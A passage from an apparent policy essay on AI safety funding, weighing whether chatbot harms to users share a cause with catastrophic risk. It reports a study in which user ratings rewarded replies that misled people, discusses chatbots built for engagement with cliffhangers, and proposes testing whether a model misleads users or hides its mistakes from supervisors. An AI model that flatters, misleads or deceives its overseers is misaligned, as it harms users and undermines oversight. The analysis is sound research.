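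The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users hadn't noticed. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people.

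The team then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model was neither encouraging such replies nor protecting users from them.

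This only partly supports the shared-cause argument. Users' approval does diverge from their longer-term interests, as the argument predicts. But in most of the worrying conversations, users were asking for confirmation or instructions, and nothing suggests that Claude was trying to prolong their use. The study also covers only one company's product, rated by that company's own models, and looks at each conversation separately. Risky conversations became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the choice of which conversations to rate had changed.

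The connection with a wider loss of human power is more speculative. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that people working with AI will outcompete people working alone before AI replaces either. If the people working with AI let it make their value judgements, important work could drift away from what anyone wants. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that societies could lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if individual users kept their own beliefs and values. In that case, making chatbots better at respecting users' judgement would not prevent the loss of control.

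### When the wrong target is what the company wants

The main objection to the shared-cause argument is that a company may deliberately design a chatbot for engagement. If the chatbot then keeps people talking, it is doing what its developer intended, and better alignment with the developer's intentions would make it do so more reliably.

Something like this has happened in social media. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a former Facebook worker says that "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement", which affects the share price. Managers in that position can find out what their product is doing without a new training method. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned. It notes that the public usually bears the costs unless a court finds the company liable.

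The objection has less force if alignment includes the user's interests. Gabriel and Keeling count an AI system as misaligned if it serves its developer at the user's expense. Drawing on their analysis, Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer of a chatbot for long-term use owes its users duties like those of a trustee, because users rely on choices they can't see or check and the company has designed the product to seem to act on their behalf. Loyalty would then require the company to deal with any conflict between users' interests and the usage figures that shape the chatbot's training. Courts have recognised such duties in other relationships even where a contract denied them. A breach also wouldn't require measurable harm, which would help with effects that take years to appear.

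A philosophical definition won't change what a company does unless someone persuades a court or legislature to enforce the duty. Legal scholars still disagree about an older proposal to treat digital services as "information fiduciaries".

Harms that share a cause may still need different remedies. OpenAI made GPT-4o flatter people by accident, so research on reward signals could help both the company and its users, and similar methods might help with more dangerous systems. But when a company wants its chatbot to use cliffhangers, the useful research is on showing regulators and customers what the cliffhangers do. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues think that making AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to keep society under human control. Funders who accept the shared-cause argument therefore still have to choose between projects.

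### By what right a few people choose

In 2025, one organisation, funded mainly by two people, supplied 72% of the money that Manifund counted. Gebru and colleagues object to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders" or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. They want a say for the people most affected, such as migrants subject to automated border surveillance, gig workers, and artists whose work companies have used without permission.

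Silva makes a related complaint about frontier safety frameworks, which companies design internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation. Most of them set no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Under NVIDIA's, large-scale unlawful discrimination triggers a review by an ethics committee. Because the frameworks influence which tests researchers build, a company's own definition of danger can affect the research agenda well beyond that company.

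Ordinary people's worries differ from the large funders' priorities. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, though they expected both kinds of harm to be about equally serious. They worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. *Particip-AI* (2024) asked members of the public to imagine uses for AI and what could go wrong. When they considered misuse and unintended consequences, 35.3% of the harms they named were social or psychological and 32.5% were economic.

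| What people worry about | Money announced for it |
|---|---|
| Job losses | £10 million a year from the British government for research on how AI will change work; a share of Humanity AI's roughly $100 million a year |
| Misinformation | A share of Humanity AI's money, through its work on democracy; the US National Science Foundation ended grants on the subject in 2025 |
| Social and psychological effects | $5 million from OpenAI for research on teenagers; some experiments at the UK AI Security Institute |
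| Catastrophe | Most of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 |

The gap is large, but the surveys can't show what a fair budget would look like. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through a website for paid survey participants and balanced the sample by gender and political ideology, which doesn't make it representative. *Particip-AI* asked about uses that participants imagined themselves, so extinction was unlikely to come up. Neither survey asked people how to divide money. The surveys also give little support to research on cliffhangers or covert advertising in particular, since people worried more about jobs and false information.

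Donors can reply that the money is theirs. If Moskovitz and Tuna could not choose its purpose, they might give it to something other than AI research. This is a fair defence of making a grant, but a weaker one of the influence that comes with it. Their grants help determine which experts governments listen to, and the public often pays part of the cost through tax relief on donations.

Expertise is a better defence, because most people cannot judge whether a model could help someone make a virus, and they tend to notice dangers that have already hurt somebody. Before 2020, a public vote on medical research would probably have given little to pandemic preparation. But expert judgement has weaknesses too. People who have spent their careers on one danger have good reason to think it important. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also ranked overreliance on AI eighth among their worries,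 far higher than its place in large funders' calls for proposals would suggest.

Independent donors also protect research from elected governments. When an elected administration ended grants for research on misinformation, private money was one of the few alternatives for the researchers who lost them. The critics need such donors too. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the study by Strauss and colleagues that criticises companies for neglecting harms to users. Relying on rich donors is therefore less of a problem than relying on so few of them for most of the funding.

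Companies have a weaker claim than donors to choose which harms to study. If a donor overlooks a harm, someone else can fund the work, but a company that refuses to study its own chatbot may be causing the harm and may hold the only evidence of it.

### Opening up deployment data

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers structured access to deployment data, including logs of how products behave, business figures and the material used to fine-tune models. Commercial software for monitoring chatbots already collects much of this data in standard formats. Access could be tiered. Anyone could see summary statistics, approved researchers could run their own analyses on anonymised records, and a few could examine the most sensitive material on the company's computers.

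Companies would pay to build and run the system, while funders or universities would pay for the research. Companies are unlikely to volunteer, because the records could help people sue them. Strauss and colleagues therefore think that a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that share data, will probably be necessary. A badly written safe harbour could take away injured users' right to compensation. A safer one would protect companies from claims over sharing the data but leave them liable for the harm itself.

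The other danger is to privacy, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. The Anthropic study suggests a way to reduce it. The researchers published the instructions they gave Claude for rating conversations, and other companies could run the same instructions on their own records and release only the totals. The doctoral student could then study how often users say goodbye twice without having to read their conversations. But the student would have to trust the company to run the analysis honestly on a complete set of records. Meta's undisclosed measures during the 2020 election show why an independent auditor should check both the analysis and the records.

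### Reserving money for harms to users

Funders could also set aside a fixed share of their budgets. One percent of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026 would be $18.5 million, enough for about 60 studies at $300,000 each. Other projects would lose a little funding unless the fund attracted donors new to AI safety.

The money could easily go to the wrong work. Researchers would have a reason to relabel what they already do, and a fund for "harms to users" might end up paying for more automated tests of sycophancy. Requiring each project to measure an effect on people would help prevent this. If there were too few good applicants, staff might also approve weak studies just to spend the budget, so the fund should be able to save money for later years.

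In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, which had no guaranteed money, directed less than its planned minimum, although the round as a whole went well over budget. A guaranteed share would have prevented the shortfall, but it can also become a maximum if other grantmakers decide that harms to users are now someone else's responsibility.

### A levy on AI companies

A levy would make companies pay for research without letting them choose the researchers. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, 20 times what OpenAI offered for its programme on teenagers. Companies might pass some of the cost on to customers. The case for a levy rests on the market failure that *Moloch's Bargain* describes, in which companies profit from a more persuasive product and the public bears much of the harm.

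A levy on revenue gives a company no reason to behave better, because it pays the same whether or not its chatbot uses cliffhangers. A levy on minutes of use would discourage cliffhangers, but it would also tax a long, useful algebra lesson. Companies might also cite their payments as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

Who controls the money would matter even more than the rate. A new government could cancel topics chosen by ministers, and companies with seats on the board could favour questions harmless to them. An independent board with long, fixed terms would be safer from both risks, though its income would still rise and fall with the industry it was investigating.

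### Joint research problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on "bridging problems", questions that both fields need to answer. They do not expect the two groups to agree about philosophy first. They found that both groups are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they suggest workshops where opponents debate directly, followed by jointly designed tests and standards.

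Manipulation would be a natural subject for a joint team, which could train one model to win approval, then measure whether it misleads a lonely user about their family and a supervisor about its own mistakes. If one safeguard stopped both behaviours, that would provide some much-needed evidence for the shared-cause argument. If the model stopped misleading the supervisor but still misled the user, funders would know they had to pay separately for work on protecting users.

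This is the cheapest of the four proposals. Existing funders could pay for it through a joint call that required a partner from each field, and the main extra demand would be on researchers' time. But applicants might form partnerships in name only, for example by adding a psychologist's name to an ordinary alignment project. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise the risk that one side will use the other's concerns as cover without changing its methods. Their evidence shows that the fields' subjects overlap, but not that joint projects produce better research.

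Work on joint problems would also leave out harms that interest only one field. Safety researchers might learn nothing about loss of control from a study of covert advertising, and ethics researchers might learn nothing about today's users from a study of how a model hides its plans. If funders came to prefer projects that served both fields, both studies would become harder to fund.
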